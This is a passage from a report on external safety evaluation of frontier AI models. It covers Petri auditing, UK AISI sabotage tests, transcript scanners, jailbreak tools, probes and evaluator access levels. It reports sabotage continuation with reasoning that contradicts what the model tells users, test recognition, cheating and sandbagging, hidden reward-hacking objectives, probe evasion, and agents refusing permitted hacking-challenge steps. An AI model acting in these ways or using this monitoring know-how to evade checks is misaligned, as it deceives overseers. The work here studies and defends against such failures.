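Developers have published less about how they use Inspect. Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, wrote that Anthropic, DeepMind and "Grok" (the name of xAI's model) had adopted it. He was introducing a lecture by JJ Allaire, who developed the software, and he didn't say which tests the companies ran on it. The evidence is better for Anthropic, which tests its own models with a tool called Petri. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety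 audits* reports that Petri is based on Inspect.

### Petri, an automated auditor

Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, tests whether a model lies or works against its user by having another model hold a long conversation with it. A fixed list of questions is poorly suited to this because such behaviour may appear only after a long exchange. *Petri* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the tool's first use, on 14 frontier models.

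A person first writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to create. An auditor model then creates it by writing the background instructions for the model under test (the target), playing the user and inventing the results of any tool calls. If the target calls a tool to send an email, for example, the auditor writes the reply a mail server would give. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. Finally, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.

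Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the second version, which came with 181 seed instructions. Anthropic ran each one with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Using judges from rival companies reduces the risk of bias towards any one company's models. The scores run from 0 to 1. Anthropic warns that they are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on how many scenarios invite each kind of misconduct.

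Anthropic says Petri has been part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed development of the tool to Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it did this to keep Petri independent of any AI company so that people would trust the results. The transfer should make it harder for one developer to skew the tool in its own favour, though Anthropic itself still runs the tests on Claude.

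UK AISI has used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of tests on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each scenario cast the tested model as a research assistant inside an AI company. It might be asked to produce training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and in some scenarios the data was meant for the tested model. The tested model could sabotage the research by quietly doing the work badly.

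The judge flagged some transcripts as sabotage. The researchers read a subset of them and found only false alarms, so they reported no sabotage by any of the four models. The result is weaker for GPT-5 because they could read the full chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) only for Anthropic's models.

Auditors also make mistakes. Souly and colleagues told their auditor to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks look suspicious. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about solving students' homework instead of giving teaching advice. Some models refused such tasks, so the refusal rate partly reflected the auditor's instructions.

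Rewinding makes the results harder to count. Suppose a target model generates a comment that the situation looks like a test, the auditor rewinds, the model generates a similar comment, and after another rewind it generates none. Testers who count only the last branch would record no awareness. Those who count awareness in any branch would record it as present, and those who average the branches would get two thirds. Souly and colleagues calculated all three. A developer that reports only the last branch will usually make its model look better.

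UK AISI later expanded the suite to 297 scenarios and tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* again reports no spontaneous sabotage and attributes the few cases the judge flagged to errors by the judge.

The institute also added a harder test, in which a separate model wrote the opening of a sabotage attempt and the model being tested had to continue from there. Mythos Preview carried on the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning contradicted what it told the user in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Few real tasks begin with sabotage already under way, so these figures don't predict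 how often Mythos Preview would sabotage real research, but they matter more if a company lets its AI agents take over one another's work.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Souly and colleagues found that tests run with the standard version of Petri were often recognisable because the auditor invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. They replaced this set-up with a close imitation of Claude Code, built by studying the requests that the real product sends to Anthropic's servers.

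To check how realistic the imitation was, the researchers collected records of their colleagues using Claude Code for ordinary work. They had a model summarise each task, ran the same tasks through the imitation, and asked models to tell the real records from the imitations. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios. Few real users ask an AI system to help weaken its own drive for self-preservation, so the task looks like a test even when the tools are realistic.

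With reasoning switched on, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1 per cent of cases, compared with 36.3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. A model can notice a test without mentioning it, so the lower rate does not establish that Opus 4.5 noticed fewer tests. When the researchers asked both models directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling sabotage tests from real work.

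To reduce this suspicion in Petri 2.0, Anthropic had another model check each of the auditor's messages and send implausible ones back for rewriting. It also rewrote the seed instructions. Together, the two changes cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion that they were being tested by a median of 47.3 per cent. Some models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which could have been mistaken for better behaviour. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that some models had probably just missed the cues meant to prompt such actions, because the cues were now less obvious.

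Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0, can run a test with the model's real background instructions and scaffolding. A developer already has both, whereas UK AISI had to reconstruct Claude Code from the outside. Developers that want realistic outside tests should share these materials with evaluators.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

A score doesn't show why a model failed, and evaluators don't have time to read every transcript. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, a companion to Inspect, to help with this. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the tool runs scanners, small programs that each look for one thing in a transcript, such as a refusal or a missing tool. Some scanners search for fixed words, and others use a language model to judge the transcript.

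Dubois and colleagues used Scout to investigate unexpectedly low scores on hacking challenges. They first read some of the failed runs and saw agents decline important steps as "too dangerous" or give up halfway. They then searched all the transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but the search missed many refusals because models refuse in many ways.

They then wrote a scanner that used a language model to label transcripts as no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or complete refusal. In the first small batches, the model sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of labelling the transcript, so they reworded its instructions. On 400 samples, the scanner's labels matched a researcher's 99 per cent of the time. It scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. After reviewing the errors, they widened the definition of indirect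 refusal to include agents that gave up by claiming a challenge was unsolvable.

The result is impressive, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and the same accuracy is unlikely for something as subtle as sabotage. Dubois and colleagues also name GPT-5 as the scanner's model but then attribute the result to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced it. This matters because they advise testers to revalidate a scanner after changing its model.

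Docent, from the nonprofit Transluce, is another tool for analysing transcripts. Dubois and colleagues, citing Transluce's introduction to Docent, describe a fault in AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Error messages had shown models the test files' full paths, which included a folder named "benchmark". A model that saw this could work out that it was being tested, and the problem would not be visible in the final score.

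Transcripts can also show that a score is too high, for example because an agent found the answer by an unintended shortcut instead of using the skill the challenge was meant to test. CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used Inspect to build a system in which language models searched them for cheating. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. METR runs scanners for cheating, broken test environments and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. All these scanners work from text alone, unlike interpretability tools, which can read a model's activations.

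### Adaptive attack tools

A fixed list of attacks soon becomes a poor test of safeguards, because developers can train a model to resist everything on the list. An adaptive attack tool writes an attack, revises it based on the model's response and tries again. Gray Swan, an AI security company, makes one called Shade, and Anthropic has reported Shade results in its system cards. UK AISI has developed its own automated attack technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which generates "universal jailbreaks", attacks that bypass a system's safeguards on many different requests.

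Results from such a tool mean little without the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An adaptive attacker may do better by learning from failed attempts. A developer should report both the success rate for a single attempt and the share of targets on which at least one attempt succeeded within the full number allowed. It should also say whether it tested the model alone or the whole product, which may have filters and account bans that stop an attacker before the hundredth attempt.

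### Where the software runs and what leaves the company

A developer can run Inspect, Scout and Petri on its own machines, and outsiders can read their code to check how they produce a score. An open licence also makes it easier to change suppliers. A vendor with a proprietary attack tool can keep its methods from developers who might otherwise train their models to resist them, but readers have to trust the vendor's account of how thoroughly the tool attacked the model. A vendor that hosts the tool also receives the model's answers.

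Even when a developer runs the software in-house, using another company's model as the judge means sending that company the transcripts to be marked, which may contain an unreleased model's answers or instructions for a dangerous experiment. The developer can avoid this by using its own model as the judge, though that judge may be biased towards the developer's models, or by running an open-weight judge on its own computers, which Inspect supports. If it needs a competitor's stronger model, it can remove sensitive passages from the transcripts first, but the judge may then lack information needed to mark the answers.

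When an evaluator runs the harness on its own machines and tests the model through the developer's API, the test questions pass through the developer's servers. A developer that kept them could train its next model on them. OpenAI offers outside assessors "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it doesn't store what they send. The logs remain on the evaluator's machines, but OpenAI's published contract excerpts class the outputs of unreleased models, and any work the evaluator produces from them, as confidential. Evaluators should settle where the logs will go before the first run, particularly if they plan to analyse them with a third company's model.

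### From 200 runs to a reported figure

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its new model can find a flaw in a small program and explain it. The dataset has 200 programs, each with an expert's description of its flaw. The solver is an agent that can run commands and Python code in a sandbox without internet access. The model gets one run on each program, and a judge from another company compares its explanation with the expert's. The model succeeds on 120 programs, or 60 per cent.

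If the judge makes no mistakes, the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 200 runs. The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the success rate and n is the number of runs. With p = 0.6 and n = 200, it is about 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 53 to 67 per cent. A rival that scored 65 per cent on a similar test would not be clearly better.

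This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the developer had used 20 programs and run the model ten times on each, it would still have 200 runs but would know much less about how the model handles other programs. In the extreme case, the model solves each program either every time or never, so the 200 runs give only 20 independent results and the standard error is about 11 points.

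Suppose the judge mislabels 5 per cent of runs, with the same error rate for successes and failures. It marks six of the 120 real successes as failures and four of the 80 real failures as successes. The reported total is then 118 successes, or 59 per cent, because the errors nearly cancel out. If all ten mistakes went the same way, the figure would be 55 or 65 per cent. Running the model on 800 programs would halve the standard error but would not make the judge more accurate.

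The same judge does far more damage when the behaviour is rare.

| True rate | Rate reported by a judge that mislabels 5% of runs either way |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 2% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 60% | 59% |
| 95% | 90.5% |

If the developer were testing for sabotage, this judge would flag ten of 200 runs by a model that never sabotaged anything. Reading the flagged transcripts, as UK AISI did, catches these false alarms but not sabotage that the judge missed, so Dubois and colleagues advise reading some of the unflagged transcripts too.

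A developer can correct the reported rate if people mark a random sample of transcripts and measure the judge's mistakes. Let f be the share of real failures that the judge passes, and m the share of real successes that it fails. The corrected rate is (reported rate − f)/(1 − f − m). In this example it is (0.59 − 0.05)/0.90, or 60 per cent, which is the true rate. The correction raises the standard error from 3.5 to about 3.9 points, and uncertainty about f and m raises it further. With only 50 marked transcripts, an estimated error rate of 5 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, so the sample needs to be larger.

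The system card could then report a corrected success rate of 60 per cent, with a standard error of at least 3.9 points, from one attempt at each of 200 programs. It should also list the judge, the Inspect version, the message limit and the number of transcripts that people checked.

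## Using outside interpretability tools on a developer's models

Transcript scanners can't detect what a model doesn't write down, so interpretability researchers look for it in the model's activations. These are lists of numbers, often several thousand long, that each layer of the model computes for every token.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. Suppose a developer wants a probe for deception. Its testers collect a few thousand passages in which a model either deceives someone or is honest, and label each one. They run the model on all the passages, save the activations from one layer and fit the probe to the labels. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on such tools gives the formula for a linear probe:

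ŷ = W·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, W is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and ŷ is the score. Training sets W and b so that deceptive passages score high and honest ones score low. For example, a model with only three activations might have the values 2, −1 and 0.5 for some passage. With weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and a constant of −0.6, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.5. Testers usually convert the score into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−ŷ), which gives 0.62 here. They also choose the threshold above which the probe flags a passage.

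A long session has thousands of tokens, each with its own activations, but the testers need one verdict. EleutherAI, a research group, says the usual options are to score every token separately, average the activations, or use only the last token. Averaging can hide a brief lapse because a 20-token lie in a 20,000-token session makes up only a thousandth of the average. EleutherAI proposes attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token.

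A probe may also learn the wrong thing. If all the deceptive passages in its training data come from role-play and all the honest ones from customer service, it may detect role-play rather than deception. Testers therefore need to try it on material unlike its training data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, an interpretability workshop paper, did this for conversations that might lead to serious harm. Its probes, trained on synthetic text, classified real-world data with a mean AUROC above 0.91. This means that a probe gives a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 91 per cent of the time. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors.

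### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

A probe finds only what its makers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder can help when they don't know what to look for. It is a small network that rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In its simplest form it has two steps:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The first line turns the activations h into features f, with ReLU replacing every negative number with zero. The second line computes ĥ, an approximation of the activations, from the features. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ while penalising the autoencoder for using many features. A heavier penalty leaves fewer features active and makes them easier for people to read, but it also makes the rebuilt activations less accurate. An auditor who looks only at the features will miss whatever the autoencoder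 failed to rebuild.

Testers can combine sparse autoencoders with probes. For a project on detecting personal information, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using text in several languages. Goodfire then froze the autoencoder and trained one set of probes on its features and another on the model's raw activations.

The features come without names, so a person or a language model has to read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describe what they have in common, such as "apologies". A good description should let someone predict which new passages will activate the feature, and write one that does. Unless a description is tested in these ways, it may fit little beyond the passages it was based on.

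Sparse autoencoders may prove unnecessary for some of this work. Researchers adopted them largely because individual neurons, the model's own units of computation, seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. All five authors work at Goodfire. One of them, Nick Cammarata, had earlier estimated from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (roughly, a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function. Some OpenAI staff greeted this as a historic discovery. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls it solid work but thinks the excitement was excessive, partly because people compared the 90 per cent figure with a much lower one that isn't directly comparable.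 If the claim holds up, an outside team could study the neurons directly without training an autoencoder, although it would still have to record the activations.

### Testing a label by changing the model

Bau Lab warns that a successful probe shows only that information is present in the model, and the model may not use it. For example, a layer may clearly encode whether a film review is negative while the model bases its next word on something else. To find out whether the model uses the information, testers have to change the layer's activations and see whether the output changes.

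The usual intervention is steering. Testers take the direction d that a probe or feature represents and add it to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the property. If d represents apology, a positive α should make the model apologise more and a negative α should make it apologise less. If nothing happens, the model may not use that information, or the testers may have chosen the wrong layer. If the model starts writing nonsense, α is probably too large. Once a label passes this test, testers can use the probe or feature to monitor the model or to work out why it misbehaved.

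### What has to run beside the model

Black-box tools need only an API, but a tool that reads activations needs code inside the inference server, the software that runs the model on its chips. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published in February 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of adding such code for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

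Goodfire wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia, to train a sparse autoencoder. Recording them at 100 tokens a second would have taken about a year. Goodfire therefore modified SGLang, a free inference server built for speed, but the server's shortcuts made recording harder. SGLang joins text from unrelated requests into one batch and cuts long documents into pieces. It also spreads the model over eight chips, so one chip may hold only part of a result. If a recorder simply saved whatever passed through, nobody could match the activations to the text.

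Goodfire copied the activations at a point where the chips had already combined their work, so it didn't have to assemble the parts itself. It also had the model read text prepared in advance. This is much faster than recording while the model writes, because the model can read many tokens at once but must write them one at a time.

Each copy first went into a reserved area of the chip's own memory, which took little time. A separate process then moved it to ordinary memory while the model kept running. Another process split the batches, labelled each list of activations with its document and position, compressed the data and wrote it to disk.

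A machine with eight chips recorded 14,000 tokens a second. At that speed, 3 billion tokens take about 60 hours on one machine, or six hours on ten. The compressed data for a single layer filled about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Sixty layers would need about 2 petabytes at the same rate.

Goodfire later extended the system to write changes back into the model, so it could steer Kimi's chain of thought as the model produced it. The same installation can therefore both read and change the model. A developer that wants only monitoring should check whether the vendor's code can also alter the model and, if so, switch that part off.

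Kimi's weights and SGLang's code are both public, so Goodfire could do all this without anyone's help. With a closed model, either the developer's engineers write the recorder or the vendor's engineers see the developer's inference software. The developer also has to find storage and spare chips, and someone has to recheck the recorder whenever the inference software changes.

### Monitoring real sessions

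Probes add little to the cost of running a model because they use activations the model already computes. Having a second language model of similar ability read every conversation may double the cost of running the service. Some interpretability researchers still recommend a language model for most classification. They would use a probe when cost matters, when testers can't trust what a model writes, or when the property is easier to show with examples than to describe in instructions.

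Probes may reveal fewer lies than they seem to. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) discusses a 2023 study in which Liu and colleagues compared probes with models' answers to true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. Most disagreements came from differences in confidence, and the two rarely disagreed when both were confident. The study used quiz questions and older models, though, and a model that has learned to deceive might behave differently.

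A bigger practical problem is that serious misconduct is rare. Suppose a developer runs a probe on 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad. If the probe catches 94 per cent of bad sessions and wrongly flags 8.7 per cent of safe ones, it will flag 94 bad sessions and about 8,691 safe ones, so only about one flag in 93 will be correct.

| Bad sessions in 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
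|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 8,691 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 940 | 8,613 | 9.8% |
| 10,000 | 9,400 | 7,830 | 54.6% |

If p is the share of sessions that are bad, t the share of bad sessions the probe catches and f the share of safe sessions it flags, the share of flags that are correct is pt/(pt + (1 − p)f). The AUROC does not depend on p, so a vendor can quote a high AUROC for a probe that would produce more false flags than the developer's staff could review. For half the flags to be correct in the 100-session case, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 8.7 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. A higher threshold would reduce false flags, but the probe would also miss more bad sessions.

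Reviewing the flags can cost far more than running the probe. If the probe costs $51 per 1,500 sessions, running it on all 100,000 sessions costs $3,400. If a person paid $60 an hour spends five minutes on each of the 8,785 flags, the review takes 732 hours and costs about $44,000.

Developers can use a language model to screen the sessions a probe flags before human reviewers read them. If the language model recognises 90 per cent of the bad sessions it receives and wrongly keeps 2 per cent of the safe ones, the reviewers get about 85 bad sessions and 174 safe ones, which they can read in a few days. This calculation assumes that the probe and the language model make unrelated mistakes, but both could wrongly flag legitimate security work because it looks much like hacking.

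During a training run, the overall flag rate can be useful even when most individual flags are wrong. Suppose the developer tests each checkpoint on 100,000 sessions. If bad sessions rise from 0.1 to 2 per cent between two checkpoints, the flag rate rises from 8.8 to 10.4 per cent, far more than chance would explain. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would move the flag rate by less than a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance. Training also changes the activations, so the probe may start flagging more safe sessions even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed, and someone still has to read a sample of sessions from each checkpoint to check for this.

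### Debugging and training on the signal

Goodfire was founded in 2024 and sells interpretability tools and services. Its early product, Ember, let customers inspect and modify open models such as Llama 3.3 70B through an API, without setting up the machinery themselves. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes a newer product, Silico, as an agent that takes a research goal, plans experiments, runs them across many computers and returns results that people can inspect. Silico's tools include probes, sparse autoencoders and data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to the training examples that caused it.

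Goodfire tried this sort of debugging on models from Ai2, a nonprofit institute that publishes the full recipe for the later stages of their training. According to Ai2, Goodfire predicted changes in behaviour before a full training run. It also traced a decline in safety to individual preference examples (pairs of answers in which one is marked as better) and tested changes meant to correct the decline. Tracing a problem to specific examples is more useful to a developer than a warning that the problem exists, because its staff can remove or rewrite those examples. However, this requires access to the training data, which closed developers rarely show to outsiders.

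In November 2026 Goodfire announced a method that uses a probe's signal as part of the reward during training. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says that using a probe to penalise this cheating sharply reduced it. So far the company has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

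A model trained against a probe may learn to avoid setting it off while continuing to cheat. *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two of Goodfire's founders, raises this worry, and the founders accept that it calls for paranoia. A developer that trains on one probe should at least keep others out of training to check the result. Even those may fail if the training moves the relevant information somewhere that none of them reads. Testers also need evidence from behaviour, such as whether the model opened the file.

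### Goodfire's work at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Goodfire and three other organisations for what it calls embedded assessments. In text that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI says that Goodfire will place interpretability researchers in the company and use its own platform to analyse model internals. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work progresses.

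The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, reports from Goodfire's announcement that the researchers will have deep access to internal models and systems, including signals from inside a model during training. They will focus on "model forensics", examining a model's computations for known risks and for anomalies that ordinary monitoring may miss. For example, if the flag rate of a probe for cheating jumped halfway through a training run, they might find the checkpoint where the rise began, compare the active features before and after it, and look for the training examples responsible.

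This could reasonably be called an independent assessment. Goodfire uses its own tools and may find problems that OpenAI's staff have overlooked. It also intends to publish, and it stayed independent after OpenAI explored buying it.

Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he welcomes the extra help. The published terms mostly support his view. Apollo Research, another of the four, will assess specific claims about OpenAI's models and publish its conclusions in two reports. OpenAI's description of Goodfire's task includes no such claims. Goodfire is to look for faults so that OpenAI can fix them, and "learnings" could mean a paper about a new technique that tells readers little about whether OpenAI's models are safe.

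This may still be the most useful of the four arrangements for safety, since a fault that engineers fix during training never reaches users. But outsiders shouldn't count it as a check on OpenAI until Goodfire publishes its findings about particular models, including unfavorable findings. If Goodfire helps repair a model, someone else should judge whether the repair worked.

### What developers build themselves

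Developers already build their own interpretability tools. OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 in 2024. Google DeepMind has developed probes for Gemini, and Booth reports that Anthropic uses probes as guardrails that flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. These companies employ many of the field's leading researchers and have full-time access to their own models, so a vendor has to offer something beyond expertise, such as extra staff, finished software or a fresh perspective.

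Much of the exchange between developers and outside tools has consisted of developers sharing their own work. Neuronpedia, a free website where people can look up features and the text that activates them, hosts sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its open-weight Gemma models. Anthropic also worked with the site when releasing its tools for tracing a model's internal steps. Outsiders can use these resources to learn the methods and check published claims about open models, but not to examine the internals of an unreleased Claude or Gemini model.

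### Whether the tools help auditors

To measure whether interpretability helps, researchers need models whose hidden properties they already know. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends testing interpretability methods on such models, for example by trying to uncover the hidden goal of a "model organism", a model that researchers have deliberately given some flaw.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an early test of this kind. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

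This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but weaker evidence that interpretability does. The successful teams could search the training data as well as the activations, and a developer could share training data without installing any interpretability tool. Four teams and one model are also too few to separate the effect of data access from that of interpretability.

*AuditBench* (2026) used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to reveal it when asked. The researchers gave an AI agent different sets of tools and compared how well it identified the behaviours with each set. Some interpretability tools helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, particularly ones that used other models to generate varied prompts. Several tools that worked well on their own did little for the agent, which may have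 failed to use them or been unable to pick out the useful parts of their output. A skilled human might do better, but a developer that plans to automate its audits should test a tool with its own agent before buying it.

Sparse autoencoders have also had disappointing results as classifiers. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on autoencoder features, especially on kinds of text that were not in the training data. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority in its research.

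The DeepMind result is consistent with the success of the auditing teams, some of whom used sparse autoencoders. The DeepMind researchers knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples, and in those conditions a linear probe is simpler and probably better. The auditing teams didn't know what they were looking for, and a list of readable features can suggest an idea to investigate even if it would work poorly for monitoring. A developer should therefore ask vendors for different evidence for each use. For monitoring, it needs the tool's error rates on its own traffic, compared with those of a linear probe and a language model. For open-ended audits, it needs to know how often people with the tool found planted flaws that people without it missed.

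### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

Testers can use steering to study how evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, affects its behaviour. They find the direction in the model's activations that represents "this is a test", suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, and misconduct rose in some tests. One explanation is that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

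Suppressing a direction could make the model less careful in real use, because the direction may also represent suspicion or caution. A model may use the same information to detect something odd about a test and something odd about a request. Strong steering can also damage the model's reasoning in general, which may cause it to do harmful things by mistake.

Testers need controls to separate these explanations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of 1,000 normal runs and in 8 per cent of 1,000 runs with the test direction suppressed. The testers repeat the experiment with a random direction of the same strength and get 3 per cent, which seems to rule out general damage. They then suppress a meaningful but irrelevant direction, such as one for formal writing, and get 7 per cent. With samples of this size, the difference between 7 and 8 per cent could be due to chance. Suppressing any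 direction the model uses may therefore cause most of the increase, so the experiment provides little evidence about evaluation awareness.

Steering may stop a model from commenting on a test without stopping it from recognizing one, so testers can look for recognition with a separate probe, trained on different examples and at a later layer. They can also check that the steered model still solves ordinary tasks as well as before. They should also steer the model on realistic tasks that give no hint of a test. If misconduct rises as much there as in the tests, the steering has probably made the model behave worse in general.

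## Setting the level of access and the time allowed

An evaluator can't run a probe without the model's activations, and developers rarely give outsiders any. Before an evaluation starts, the developer and the evaluator have to agree on what access the evaluator will get and for how long. Their agreement limits what the evaluator can discover, however good its tests are.

### What an evaluator can be given

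*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) splits access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. The table covers the first two.

| What the developer shares | Question it helps answer | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Final model, before release | What will customers be able to do with it? | Unannounced abilities |
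| Earlier checkpoints | When did an ability appear, and did later training hide it? | The company's progress between versions |
| Version without refusals | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | A model that will help with an attack |
| Chain of thought | Did the model fail, refuse or decide to hold back? | Reasoning that a rival could train on |
| Log-probabilities | How likely is an answer that the model rarely gives? | Clues to the model's size and design |
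| Fine-tuning | Can further training bring out a hidden ability? | Ways to strip safeguards, and the dangerous model that results |
| Activations | Does the model register something it doesn't write? | Material for reconstructing parts of the model |
| Weights | Almost any question about the model itself, given enough time | The whole model, if someone steals it |
| Training data | Did the model study dangerous material or the test questions? | Data sources and the methods of selecting them |
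| Internal documents | Did the company's own tests agree, and how do its safeguards work? | Known weaknesses and business secrets |

An evaluator with a single checkpoint may miss capabilities that other checkpoints show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that some checkpoints did better on tests related to biological and other weapons, while others did better on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic therefore used the highest score that any checkpoint achieved, which an outside team with only one checkpoint could not have done.

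Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token, whereas an ordinary API may show only the token it chose. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30 per cent of the time, a black-box tester who asks it 100 times gets an estimate with a standard error of 4.6 points. A tester who can see the probabilities can read off the 30 per cent from one query. The advantage shrinks if the model reasons before it answers, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it wrote, and the tester has to sample the reasoning many times.

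Evaluators rarely need a copy of the weights. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and return activations or run fine-tuning jobs through an API, or it can let evaluators work on its premises.

Reviewers can use internal documents to answer questions about the company that no test of the model could settle. METR (2026), for instance, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR used non-public material that Anthropic provided for the review, as well as some it had seen during an earlier review.

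### The access levels proposed for the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice says that evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but does not specify what that means in practice. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (AL1 to AL3), each including everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, checkpoints, a version without refusals, chain of thought, safety filters on or off | Background instructions, topics in the training data, statements about internal test results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
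| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, sampling settings, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Tool configurations, descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Models with much greater abilities |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Cases where the release decision depends on the result |

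Gradients show how small changes inside the model, or in the text it reads, would change its output.

The Code describes three standards a company could use to meet the requirement: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They reason partly from the Code's rules for testing after release, which require companies to give evaluators the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Sharing these before release should carry similar risks and costs, so they conclude that companies probably have to do that too. Their interpretation is sensible, but no regulator has to accept it.

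The Code may already call for more than AL1. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the relevant appendices as giving outside evaluators adequate access, with activations and gradients among the examples. Apollo Research treats the same passage as describing what a company's own evaluators receive. Under the first reading, a company might have to justify withholding activations from outsiders, whereas under the second, sharing them would go beyond what the Code requires.

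A contract should list the specific items an access level includes, because the labels can mislead. AL1 requires 20 business days, more than most recent evaluators have had, even though its label sounds undemanding. AL2 is called "grey-box" access, a term that Charnock and colleagues elsewhere use to include limited access to activations. But their list for AL2 omits activations, so an evaluator given only the listed items could not run a probe.

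### The argument against black-box testing

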